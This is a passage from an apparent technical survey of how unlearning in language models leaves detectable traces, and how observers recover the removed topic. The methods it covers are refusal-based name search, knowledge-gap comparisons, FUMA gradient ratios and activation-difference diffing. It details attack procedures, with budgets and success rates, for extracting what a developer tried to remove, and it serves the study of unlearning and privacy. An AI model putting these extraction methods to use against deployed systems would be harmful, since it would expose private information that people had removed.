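Gradient ascent specifies nothing in place of the true answer. To see where the freed probability goes, take the scores $z_j$ that a model assigns to possible next tokens and the probabilities $p_j$ that it computes from them. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of size $\eta$ would change them as follows:

$$z_{\text{true}} \to z_{\text{true}} - \eta\,(1-p_{\text{true}}), \qquad z_j \to z_j + \eta\,p_j \quad \text{for every other token } j.$$

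Each wrong token gains in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely wrong token pulls further ahead with every step. Suppose that, when asked for Montenegro's genre, the model initially gives historical fiction a 70% probability, romance 20%, mystery 7% and horror 3%. As training lowers the probability of historical fiction, romance ends up with nearly all of the probability. Real training adjusts weights that all questions share, so the favoured tokens can also appear in replies on other topics.

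Gu and colleagues observed the same concentration of probability. After gradient ascent or NPO, the entropy of the first answer token fell sharply, and a few rare or irrelevant tokens received very high scores. Scrambled activations would be expected to spread probability out and raise entropy, so an observer with access to token probabilities can look for either unusually low or unusually high entropy on a forgotten topic.

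Concentrated scores can also look like an admission of ignorance. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions on the removed topic. Models treated with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often, but they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". The NPO model had acquired a preference for the letter E. When the researchers shuffled the options, it picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the sentence about the weather 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

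In free text, an unlearned model can repeat itself endlessly. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives another example involving Raven Marais, an invented author from *TOFU*. The original model described Marais as pushing the boundaries of a film genre, but after gradient ascent it just repeated the word "always". The model was just as incoherent about authors it should have retained, so the reply showed that something had gone wrong but didn't identify Marais as the removed topic.

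Tiwary and colleagues measured how well abnormal replies identify the forgotten authors. They scored each reply for abnormality and computed the chance that a random reply about a forgotten author scored higher than a random reply from a comparison set. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups. For gradient ascent the value was 0.40, so replies about forgotten authors looked slightly less abnormal than the others. The value was 0.23 away from 0.5 for RMU and 0.37 away for gradient difference, the largest gap among the eleven methods. Even with the larger gaps, the two groups' scores overlap a lot, and some text-only tests of a single question do little better than chance, so an observer has to combine many replies.

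NPO doesn't always lead to repetition, because its updates shrink once the true answer has become unlikely. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues saw fluent sentences with wrong details, and they suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. In their tests, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to a retrained one on the forgotten authors, and raising it to 5 undid some of the gain. But Gu and colleagues' NPO model, which had unlearned hazardous biology, produced abnormal repeated tokens. An observer therefore can't predict the trace from the method alone, and the size of the topic, the length of training and the retain data probably all matter.

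### Refusals that training puts there

Refusal training leaves the most recognisable text because the developer chooses that text. In Gu and colleagues' tests, an RMU model that had also gone through refusal training refused 63% of questions on the removed topic, about 34 times the original model's rate. The researchers also found that this kind of training tends to tie "I don't know" to particular phrases, and that models often answer when someone rewords the question. An observer might therefore ask about the removed person and still not get a refusal.

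The model also dropped many of its refusals when the researchers followed up with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" It maintained about 41% of them, compared with about 83% for the original model, though the original had refused only roughly two dozen times, so its figure is rough. If the difference holds up, a refusal that gives way after one such question would itself hint that training had produced it.

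Gu and colleagues consider unstable refusals a form of dishonesty and propose a remedy called ReVa. Like LUNAR, it moves activations on questions about the forgotten content towards a region where the model already declines to answer. When ReVa was applied after RMU, the model refused 61% of the questions and maintained about 75% of those refusals. This helps users who want to know what the model can't answer. It also gives anyone looking for the removed topic a steadier signal than RMU alone, which produced almost no refusals.

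### Wrong answers that read normally

A fluent wrong answer is the hardest reply to recognise as a sign of unlearning. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked a model what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted in 2023. The original model correctly answered 6.5%, and the unlearned model answered 7%. Anyone who didn't know the correct figure would have no reason to doubt the second answer, and even someone who knew it might take the error for an ordinary language model mistake.

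They traced such errors to words in the question by deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the answer's probability changed, which showed the words each answer depended on. For news questions that the unlearned models still got right, these words largely matched the ones the original model relied on in 70% of cases, compared with 35% for questions the models now got wrong. The test requires token probabilities and access to the original model, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

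*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model several plausible alternatives to each answer it should forget, while lowering the probability of the true one. Only lowering the true answer's probability, as NPO does, could leave the model unable to write coherent replies about the forgotten material. Training only on the alternatives didn't remove enough of what the model had learned.

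For Montenegro, such a model might name romance or mystery in a well-formed sentence. Gu and colleagues object that a made-up fact misleads users more than admitting ignorance would. They have a point, so a developer who wants to hide the removal from observers may also have to deceive users.

### Searching for the forgotten name

The attacker in Au and colleagues' study has only the model's written replies and a collection of retained questions, which supply names to ask about and ways to phrase the questions.

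The experiments used three test sets, each with its own target:

- TOFU, where the model had to forget facts about the invented author Jaime Vasquez.
- PISTOL, where the target was the relation between two invented companies, Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA.
- DUSK, a set in which the forgotten and retained material overlap, where the target was a person named Roland Lancaster.

For each test set, Au and colleagues applied DPO, NPO and LUNAR to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, and ran the search with three random seeds.

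The Targeted Active Search method begins by replacing the names in the retained questions with blanks. A language model then rewrites the resulting templates in a common form, so that in TOFU, "Can you mention the birthplace of Chukwu Akabueze?" and "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" both become "Where was ___ born?" This reduced 3,606 differently worded templates to 74. The researchers kept the 30 that call for a short factual answer, since a model must either supply the fact or decline.

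The attacker fills the blank with a candidate name, asks the model the question and scores the reply as a refusal or an ordinary answer. A list of patterns detects phrases such as "I don't know" and "outside my expertise", and a text-similarity measure detects refusals worded differently. A reply such as "there is no information about her pseudonyms" doesn't count as a refusal, because it states a fact about the author.

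Each name has a running tally with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. A refusal adds 4 to $\alpha$, an ordinary answer adds 1 to $\beta$, and the current suspicion is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If questions about Vasquez drew three refusals and two answers, the tally would be 13 and 3 and the suspicion 0.81. Five ordinary answers about the author Desmet would lower the suspicion for Desmet to 0.14. In PISTOL, where a question names two companies, the attacker splits each refusal between their tallies. The attacker also keeps tallies for the question templates and gives less weight to a template that draws refusals regardless of the subject.

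The attacker first spreads up to a fifth of the questions widely over the names as a warm-up. It then uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of dividing effort between promising options and unexplored ones. It treats each name's tally as a Beta probability distribution, draws one random value from each distribution and asks about the name with the highest value. This is usually a name with many refusals, but a name that has come up only once or twice is sometimes chosen too because its distribution is wide.

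This makes the tallies hard to compare, since the search may have asked thirty questions about the leader and two about the runner-up. The search therefore uses the last tenth of its budget for a confirmation round, which asks the same number of questions about each leading candidate, from the same templates. Without that round, the search on PISTOL ranked the right pair first in at most 75% of runs, however many questions it used.

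Au and colleagues' argument for weighting refusals more heavily only partly works. Suppose the model refuses a question about a forgotten name with probability $p_1$ and a question about any other name with probability $p_0$. A refusal then changes the log-odds that the name is forgotten by $\ln(p_1/p_0)$, and an ordinary answer changes them by $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$. They assume that $p_0$ is tiny and $p_1$ is close to 1. But if $p_1$ is 90% and $p_0$ is 5%, a refusal adds 2.9 and an answer subtracts 2.3, so the two should count almost equally. If $p_1$ is 20% and $p_0$ is 1%, a refusal adds 3.0 and an answer subtracts only 0.2. The heavier weight makes sense if the model refuses only some of the questions about the forgotten person, which is plausible here because the researchers removed some facts about each target and retained others.

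### How well the search worked

Au and colleagues compared their search with four alternatives. Exhaustive search asks every question about every candidate. Random search picks questions blindly, and greedy search keeps returning to whichever candidate has drawn the strongest refusal. UCB (upper confidence bound) favours candidates with a high average refusal score but gives a bonus to those it has rarely asked about. All except exhaustive search had the same budget. The table gives the share of runs in which each search ranked the forgotten person or pair first:

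| Search | DUSK (500 questions) | PISTOL (1,000 questions) | TOFU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 30% | 19% |
| Greedy | 41% | 30% | 33% |
| UCB | 93% | 85% | 88% |
| Targeted Active Search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exhaustive (no budget limit) | 100% | 89% | Ran out of memory |

Exhaustive search sometimes failed on PISTOL, even with 18,216 questions, because unlearning also affected related questions. After learning to refuse questions about one company's contract with another, a model might also refuse questions about the first company's other contracts, or about the same pair in reverse order. Several pairs then looked equally suspicious. Random search had a similar problem on TOFU. Every run included questions about Vasquez, but most ranked somebody else first, so the difficulty was distinguishing refusals about Vasquez from the background.

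Au and colleagues' search reduces the number of questions needed on TOFU by less than their comparison suggests. They calculate that an exhaustive search would take 804,138 questions (223 names times 3,606 templates), so their 5,000 questions are 0.6% of the total. But their own search used only the 30 rewritten templates. Asking all of those about every name would take 6,690 questions, of which 5,000 is about 75%. When they let the search stop as soon as one candidate was clearly ahead, it needed an average of 2,488 questions on TOFU, 868 on PISTOL and 285 on DUSK.

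The rewritten templates may also explain Targeted Active Search's advantage over UCB on TOFU. With the original 3,606 templates, it identified Vasquez in 87.5% of runs, the same as UCB. All of the failures came from Gemma-7B. An attacker might therefore do nearly as well with a much simpler search and well-chosen questions, which if anything makes the threat more practical.

### Hiding the answer did not hide the question

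Once the search finds a name, the attacker puts it into every template, asks again and keeps the questions that draw strong refusals as guesses at the forget set. On average, these guesses covered 86% of the forgotten questions on DUSK, 95% on PISTOL and 87% on TOFU (prompt recall). The share of guesses that matched a forgotten question (prompt precision) was 68%, 66% and 58% respectively.

A match means the same person and the same topic. A language model acting as judge counted "Where was Jaime Vasquez born?" as a match for "Are the details of Jaime Vasquez's birth documented?" but rejected a guess about veterinary themes in Vasquez's books. The attacker therefore learns which areas of Vasquez's life the developer wanted removed, not the exact wording of the requests. The study also doesn't compare this attacker with one who already knows the name and guesses every template without looking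 at the replies. Standard questions about birth, parents and residence would match some of the forget set by chance, so it is unclear how much the refusals add at this stage.

The three unlearning methods gave rather different results. The last column shows answer overlap, which is the share of words in the true forgotten answer that also appear in the model's reply. Lower overlap means better suppression.

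| Method | Prompt recall | Prompt precision | Answer overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| NPO | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

LUNAR caused refusals on fewer questions than DPO and NPO did, so the attacker missed more of the forget set but made fewer wrong guesses. With DPO and NPO, the attacker found nearly all of the forget set but also mistook some retained material for it.

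NPO suppressed answers best, but it was still among the easiest methods to search for forgotten questions. The most extreme case was on PISTOL, where answer overlap was 0.000 and the search reconstructed 96% of the forgotten questions. Across the nine combinations of method and test set, answer overlap and prompt recall were almost uncorrelated (about 0.06). A developer who checks only whether the forgotten answers still appear would learn almost nothing about whether an outsider can work out what was forgotten.

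The model had not necessarily lost the answers when it stopped writing them. Au and colleagues also measured the probability it assigned to them, and NPO scored 0.51 on PISTOL, about the same as DPO and LUNAR, so the answers had not become improbable. The study did not try to recover them, which is a separate kind of attack.

The NPO models' refusals are also a little surprising, since nothing in the NPO loss rewards refusing. Au and colleagues don't explain them. Perhaps a chat model that can no longer give its usual answer tends to fall back on a refusal, which it has learned to give in many other situations. On other models, or after longer training, NPO could leave wrong answers or broken text instead, and searching for refusals would then work less well.

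### What the search takes for granted

The forgotten name must be among the candidates, so it must also appear in the retained data. Au and colleagues reason that it will, because developers usually remove only the private facts about a person and leave the public ones. That is reasonable for a politician or a large company, but less so for a private individual who appeared only in the removed document. The researchers suggest that an attacker could generate candidates from outside knowledge in such cases, but they haven't tried it.

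A refusal must also be unusual to reveal the removed topic. The test models had learned about the people and companies on the candidate list, so they could normally answer questions about them. A public chatbot has no information about most private people and may decline to discuss many of the others. Because "I don't know" is its normal reply for thousands of names, the removed one is hard to pick out. The method should work better on a specialised assistant that answers questions about every client or patient except one.

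Au and colleagues did not report running the search on a model that had never undergone unlearning. They estimate the number of forgotten names by sorting the candidates by refusal rate and cutting the list at the largest gap. Some gap is always the largest, so the procedure will return at least one name for any model. To avoid mistaking a name the model never learned for one it was made to forget, an attacker would need to know beforehand that unlearning had taken place, or set a minimum refusal rate.

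The perfect score is based on very few targets. In the main experiments, each test set had a single forgotten person or pair, so the repeated runs varied the model, method and random seed, but not the name. The forget sets were also small. Working back from the reported averages suggests that they contained about 8 questions for DUSK, 17 for PISTOL and 7 for TOFU.

Au and colleagues also removed two people at a time, testing two pairs each for DUSK and TOFU. The search always ranked both removed people above everyone else. It was less reliable at determining how many people had been removed, returning two names in 26 of 36 runs, one in 6 and three in 4. If twenty authors had been removed, an attacker would presumably find some of them quickly but struggle to establish the full list. For a whole field, such as hazardous biology, a list of names is less useful, and the attacker would have to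 search over subjects instead.

Finally, the search detects only refusals, and Au and colleagues tested neither RMU nor substitute answers. An RMU model refuses about as rarely as the original model, so the attacker would have to score incoherence, perhaps with a perplexity measure like the one Chen and colleagues used, which should be a fairly simple change. Substitute answers would be much harder to search for, because an attacker who reads that Montenegro writes romance would have to know already that the genre is wrong.

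## Finding the removed topic in one model through its gaps and side effects

An observer who knows the correct answers can score a model topic by topic and look for a knowledge gap, meaning a topic on which the model does much worse than its performance elsewhere would suggest. This can catch confident wrong answers that a search for refusals would miss, such as the wrong genre for Carmen Montenegro, whose genre is historical fiction. Refusals, inventions and noise all count as wrong, so the search doesn't depend on which unlearning method the developer used. A gap is hard to interpret, though, because without the original model the observer can't check whether the model ever knew the answers.

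### Why a gap alone is weak evidence

Most gaps have causes other than unlearning. The training data may never have covered the topic, or the developer may have filtered it out. The model may also be small and so store fewer facts.

Two unaltered models can differ as much as an original and its unlearned version. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) asked two models ordinary biology questions before unlearning anything. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 78% correctly and Zephyr-7B about 53%. An observer who had only Zephyr, and expected it to do as well as Llama, might wrongly conclude that somebody had removed biology from it. Models also differ in what they can recite. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) measured which songs and books several models could reproduce word for word, and one model may be able to recite a song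 that another cannot.

An unlearned model may still have the removed fact in its weights, but finding a fact there that the model doesn't express doesn't prove unlearning. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that ordinary language models also encode more facts than they express. In three models, scoring candidate answers by the model's internal computations revealed more knowledge than any scoring of its outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. A model that encodes Montenegro's genre but fails to give it may therefore never have undergone unlearning.

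### The comparison that makes a gap informative

A low score means much more if the model knows a lot about the topic's closest neighbours. Suppose an observer asks three models 20 questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, and some questions about famous real authors for comparison. These accuracies are invented:

| Questions about | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
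| Carmen Montenegro | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The other 199 invented authors | 85% | 12% | 40% |
| Famous real authors | 90% | 90% | 45% |

All three models do equally badly on Montenegro. Model B can answer almost nothing about any of the invented authors, so it probably was never trained on the collection. Model C is weak on every topic. Only Model A has an isolated gap, because it does well on the other authors.

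The size of the gap matters because the observer is checking 200 authors, and some will score badly by luck. If Model C has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, the probability of getting at most 2 out of 20 right is about 0.4%. Across 199 authors, the expected number of such scores is 0.7, so Montenegro's result is unremarkable. For Model A, with an 85% chance per question, a score that low would occur by luck less than once in a trillion authors.

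That calculation assumes the authors are equally easy for the model, which is roughly true in TOFU because the models received the same amount of training on each. Far more text exists about some real people than others. A fair comparison for a minor novelist would be other novelists of similar fame, period and language, and the observer would need enough of them to see how much scores normally vary.

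An observer can't tell how even a perfect isolated gap arose. A model would have the same profile as Model A if its developer had retrained it from scratch without Montenegro, or had filtered out that one author before training. This hardly matters for target leakage, because in each case the observer learns that somebody probably left Montenegro out on purpose.

### Damage to neighbouring topics

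Unlearning often causes collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that the developer meant to keep, usually on related topics. Examples include CUT's effect on virology and computer security, and the refusals that spread to related company pairs. Such damage gives an observer more topics on which to notice a gap by chance. If the damage is worse on topics closer to the target, it could also help the observer locate the target.

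Ataee and Triantafillou studied its shape with a framework called TRIAGE, published in September 2026. They measured how sensitive each weight is to a body of text $C$ by averaging its squared gradients, a gradient being the rate at which the loss changes with that weight:

$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

They then computed the relative change in these sensitivities from the original weights $\theta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta'$,

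$$\Delta(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert}.$$

They did this for text on the target, for neighbouring text that the model should still handle, and for general text from Wikipedia. The three values place each unlearned model in one of four classes. For the WMDP benchmark, they applied 12 methods to four models, with these results:

| Class | Where the sensitivities changed | Models (of 48) |
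|---|---|---|
| No-op | Less than 1.5% on any text | 12 |
| Partially localized | More on the target than on its neighbours | 4 |
| Collateral dominant | At least as much on the neighbours as on the target | 19 |
| Globally destructive | Nearly as much, or more, on general text | 13 |

The change stayed around the targeted field in 23 of the 48 models, but it was strongest at the target itself in only four. The same method can also produce different classes of change in different models. RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, while its effects were partially localized in two Llama models and collateral dominant in Zephyr-7B.

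An observer with only one model can't compute $\Delta$, which also requires the original model. They can still measure accuracy and, if they have token probabilities, perplexity. The next table gives Ataee and Triantafillou's results for six of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy lost is a percentage of the original accuracy, and the perplexity columns give the factor by which perplexity rose. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and Obliviate is another recent method.

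| Method | Accuracy lost, target | Accuracy lost, neighbours | Perplexity, target | Perplexity, neighbours | Perplexity, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate (no-op) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| RMU (partially localized) | 48.4% | 27.9% | $10^{4}$ | $10^{2}$ | 1.0 |
| Adaptive-RMU (collateral dominant) | 53.9% | 49.2% | $10^{5}$ | $10^{5}$ | 1.0 |
| NPO (collateral dominant) | 29.4% | 16.4% | $10^{31}$ | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 |
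| DPO (collateral dominant) | 9.3% | 6.6% | $10^{31}$ | $10^{28}$ | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent (globally destructive) | 55.1% | 57.4% | $10^{72}$ | $10^{70}$ | $10^{3}$ |

The perplexities are so extreme that an observer hardly needs the original model for comparison. A model that knew nothing could guess evenly among its tokens, and its perplexity would equal the size of its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama-3.1. Ignorance alone shouldn't push perplexity far above that. After NPO, perplexity on the targeted subjects was many orders of magnitude above that level, while perplexity on general text looked normal. An observer who ran texts on a hundred subjects through this model would soon find the damaged field. If the original model's perplexity on the target was around 10, which is typical, then perplexity after RMU was roughly at the level of random guessing, which is consistent with RMU's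 scrambling of activations.

Finding the exact target within the field would be harder. With RMU, loss and accuracy both got worse from general text to neighbouring subjects to the target, so an observer could use them to narrow the search. Adaptive-RMU damaged the whole field about equally. Gradient ascent did severe damage everywhere, and the loss on the target no longer stood out. Accuracy is the weaker guide, partly because Ataee and Triantafillou used only 40 questions from each question set, and partly because unlearning sometimes doesn't lower it. On Qwen3-32B, the six collateral-dominant methods left accuracy on WMDP at or slightly above its original level, even though most of them greatly raised perplexity on the targeted text.

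These patterns come from broad fields that the models learned in their main training. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the sensitivities, and perplexity rose by less than 10%. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that such a result could mean either that removing a few facts learned in fine-tuning needs little change or that the removal failed. Either way, an observer looking for Montenegro would probably find no damage to related topics to follow and would have to ask about the right author directly.

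### Damage from the choice of forget set

The damage also depends on which text the developer uses to train the model to forget. Jha and colleagues studied this with CleanSlate, a benchmark from August 2026 that covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Someone might ask a developer to stop a model reciting a song, but unlearning methods need specific passages to train on, and copies of the lyrics may be anywhere. The researchers found lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review.

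They split each work into overlapping passages and prompted the model with 100 characters at a time. A passage counted as extractable if the model assigned the next 100 characters a probability of at least 0.1%. For each of six models, they then chose 50 works to suppress, built a forget set and applied SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO.

When the forget set consisted of the same passages used in the test, the number of extractable passages from the 50 works fell by 99.4% on average. It also fell by 86.3% for works that nobody had asked to suppress, so the models had mostly lost the ability to recite songs and books in general.

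The loss is so broad that an observer can infer little from it about which works were requested for removal. Suppose the observer knows that the original model could recite 500 works, of which the developer suppressed 50, and treats the two averages as probabilities. Finding that the model can no longer recite a given passage multiplies the odds that its work was suppressed by 0.994/0.863, or about 1.15, which raises the probability from 10% to about 11%. Finding that the passage survives is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 0.5%. The observer could rule out the surviving works, but most of the works the developer didn't target would remain candidates. An observer without the original model wouldn't know which 500 works to start with.

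Jha and colleagues also built forget sets as a developer might in practice, by searching large text collections for matches. Unlearning with these sets could damage other works more than the targeted ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 17–29% of its extractable passages from the requested works, depending on the search, and 51–56% from the others. An observer who assumed that the most damaged works were the targets would have been wrong more often than right.

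Unlearning may damage how a model handles the forget set's wording as well as its subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text for damage, using generic phrasings from the forget set's answers. If a model has trouble with a common phrase, that could reveal how the forget set was written but little about its topic.

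### Searching for holes without the original model

An observer could adapt the search for knowledge holes developed in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10.

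They first wrote questions around keywords from the forget set. After RMU, 45.7% of Zephyr-7B's answers to these harmless questions received the lowest grade, compared with none of the original model's. For example, it could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, so an observer who relied on standard benchmarks would have missed nearly all of this damage.

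For a wider search, Ko and colleagues trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The question writer earned a high reward when the unlearned model answered a valid question with gibberish, and a bonus for questions unlike its earlier ones. For the model unlearned with RMU, 98.7% of the questions in the final set received the lowest grade. That figure is a poor measure of how much the model lost overall, because they kept only questions with the worst possible answers. But the automatic search did find hundreds of such questions.

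The reward depends only on the unlearned model's answers, so an observer could run the search without the original model, and the questions it finds might reveal the removed topic. Ko and colleagues discarded invalid questions, along with those that overlapped with the forget set, because overlapping questions measure intended forgetting rather than side effects. This removed 78% of the questions found for RMU, compared with 11–16% for three gradient-based methods with a different forget set. Many of the discarded RMU questions must have been about the removed topic, which is what an observer would want to find. The remaining RMU questions were also similar in meaning to those written from its forget-set keywords.

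Ko and colleagues, however, started their search from a mix of questions based on the forget set and questions based on the retain set, so part of it began close to the target. The forget set for RMU also contained a lot of ordinary biomedical text, which makes overlap more likely. It is still unknown whether a search that began with random encyclopedia topics would drift towards the removed subject, though this would be fairly easy to test. Running the same search on a model without unlearning would show how many odd failures are normal.

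Developers can't easily fix these gaps after unlearning. Ko and colleagues added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning three times with a gradient-based method. The share of keyword-based questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%, and the search after each round found new failures.

### Identifying one forgotten question from gradients

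Gaps and side effects are easiest to see when the developer has removed a lot. Deepak and colleagues tested the case where a model has unlearned only one question and answer. In their test, FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), an observer with the model's weights tries to pick out the forgotten question from a set of candidates. They built 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B.

The main comparison in a manuscript of the same study (Mou, Deepak and colleagues, *FUMA*) used 101 models. Of these, 71 had unlearned a fact about one of TOFU's invented authors, and 30 had unlearned a fact about a real celebrity. The study's abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but the attacks in the manuscript are on models treated with gradient difference.

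The researchers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training only a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. They trained the adapter on the forgotten pair 600 times.

The observer received five questions without answers. In the easy version they could be about anyone, and in the hard version all five were about the same person. These are the shares of models for which each attack ranked the forgotten question first:

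| What the observer used | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter divided by gradient elsewhere | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The loss performed poorly because questions differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Unlearning can raise a question's loss and still leave it below that of an unusual question that was never unlearned. Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning leaves a small, steep bump in the loss around the forgotten question, so the slope reveals the question even when its loss is not unusually high. As a check, they measured how sharply the loss curves at each candidate question. Before unlearning, the target's curvature didn't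 stand out. Afterwards, it was on average 0.24 standard deviations above the other candidates', which is consistent with their explanation but not a large effect.

Dividing the adapter's gradient by the gradient in the rest of the model removes much of the remaining variation. An oddly worded question produces large gradients throughout the model, so it no longer looks suspicious after the division. The adapter's gradient alone identified 79.2% of the forgotten questions.

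Even with a list of 1,000 candidates, the ratio ranked the right question first for 98% of the models. Mou and colleagues then dropped the candidate list and searched all 2,878 questions in RWKU, a test set about 200 celebrities. They first ranked the celebrities' names, then ranked every question about the top three. This found the forgotten question in 27 of 30 models. The observer needed only a rough idea of the domain, but the 2,878 questions included the forgotten one word for word, which makes the task easier than guessing how a developer might have phrased it.

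### Was it really forgetting that the attack detected?

Mou and colleagues varied the number of training passes over each fact from 100 to 900 for eight of the forgotten facts. The ratio attack identified all eight at every stage, and its margin over the runner-up grew with more training. So 600 passes weren't necessary for the attack to work, but the experiment doesn't cover runs shorter than 100 passes. Removing more facts about the same author also widened the margin.

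The attack's early successes slightly complicate the study's interpretation, because models often still gave the right answer after fewer than 600 passes. In one printed example, the model still correctly gave Brussels as the birthplace of the author Evelyn Desmet at 600 passes, and switched to Montreal only at 700. In another, a model still gave humour as the genre of the author Elijah Tan after 900. The attack therefore detects that training has concentrated on a question, whether or not the model has forgotten the answer. That is enough to leak the target, so even an unsuccessful removal can expose it. GPT-4 may have done so badly from text alone partly because some of the answers it read were correct.

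In FUMA, the observer also knows that exactly one candidate is a target. The attack ranks any questions it is given, so it would put one first even for a model that had never undergone unlearning. Mou and colleagues don't report trying it on adapters trained for other purposes, a test that would show how large a ratio ordinary fine-tuning produces.

### What remains when the developer merges the adapter

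The near-perfect score needs the adapter as a separate object. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so the model computes with

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$. The chain rule gives the adapter's own gradients as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B}=GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G.$$

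Multiplying by $A$ and $B$ keeps the part of $G$ that lies along the directions unlearning used and discards the rest, which is presumably why the adapter's gradient is so informative.

Developers often merge an adapter before release, storing only the sum $W$. The observer can then compute $G$ but no longer has $A$ or $B$ to filter it with. Since $G$ is also the gradient with respect to the frozen matrix $W_0$, the best available estimate for a merged model is Mou and colleagues' score without the adapter's gradients, which was 32.7%. The attack was right for 33 of the 101 models, while guessing would be right for about 20. This is unlikely to be luck, but the attack would still be wrong two times in three with only five candidates. The 40.5% for overall gradient size appears to include the adapter's layers, so it is probably too high for a merged model.

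Such a weak signal would help little with a long list of questions. If the scores of forgotten and other questions follow bell curves of equal width, picking the forgotten question from five candidates 32.7% of the time means that the two averages differ by about half a standard deviation. With that difference, the forgotten question would rank first among 2,878 questions roughly 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for guessing. If the developer had removed many facts about one person, an observer could do better by averaging the scores of all the questions about each person.

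Mou and colleagues found that the adapter's size made no difference, from rank 8 to rank 128. They suggest that the attack may extend to full fine-tuning, where training changes all the weights directly, but they didn't test this. Full fine-tuning leaves no adapter, so the observer couldn't form the ratio, and results from larger adapters don't show that the attack would work without one.

Another limitation of the 99% result is that the attack works best for someone who already has two models, though it appears to target only one. An observer who holds the adapter separately can switch it off to get the original model, $W_0$, then ask both models every question on the list and compare the answers, without computing any gradients. Merging the adapter removes this access to the original. If someone has published the original, though, the observer can subtract $W_0$ from $W$ to recover $BA$.

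## Reading the removed topic from activation differences

An observer who has both the original and the unlearned model can run them on the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. This is a form of model diffing, which compares a model before and after a training step to study what the step did. In fine-tuned models, the average difference is often enough to identify what the training was about, even when it is measured on unrelated text. Nobody seems to have tried this on an unlearned language model, though, and the way some unlearning methods work suggests it would fail for those methods. One study did compare language models before and after RMU with a more elaborate technique, but it scored the technique on side effects rather than on the removed topic.

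### From two models to a list of words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the simplest version, which they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 texts from a general corpus, and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For text $x$ and token position $j$, the difference is

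$$\delta_j(x)=h_j^{\text{after}}(x)-h_j^{\text{before}}(x),$$

and the average over all $N$ texts is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\delta_j(x).$$

Each difference can be modeled as a shift that training added on every text plus a remainder that depends on the particular text. Averaging keeps the shift at full size, but the remainders point in different directions and mostly cancel out. With 10,000 independent texts, their contribution shrinks by a factor of about 100.

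The result is one vector of up to several thousand numbers per position, which the observer still has to translate into words. Patchscope uses the model itself for this. The prompt contains a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, so that the model picks up the pattern of repeating. Minder and colleagues then insert the scaled average difference at the last token and record the model's most likely next words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the 10,000 texts were ordinary web pages. The logit lens is a cruder method and gave weaker results. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, directly to the difference.

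The other way to translate the difference is steering, in which the researchers add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes. They use the largest multiple that still leaves the text coherent. This exaggerates whatever the training added. In one of their models, training on only number sequences had produced a preference for cats. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

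### How often the training topic was readable

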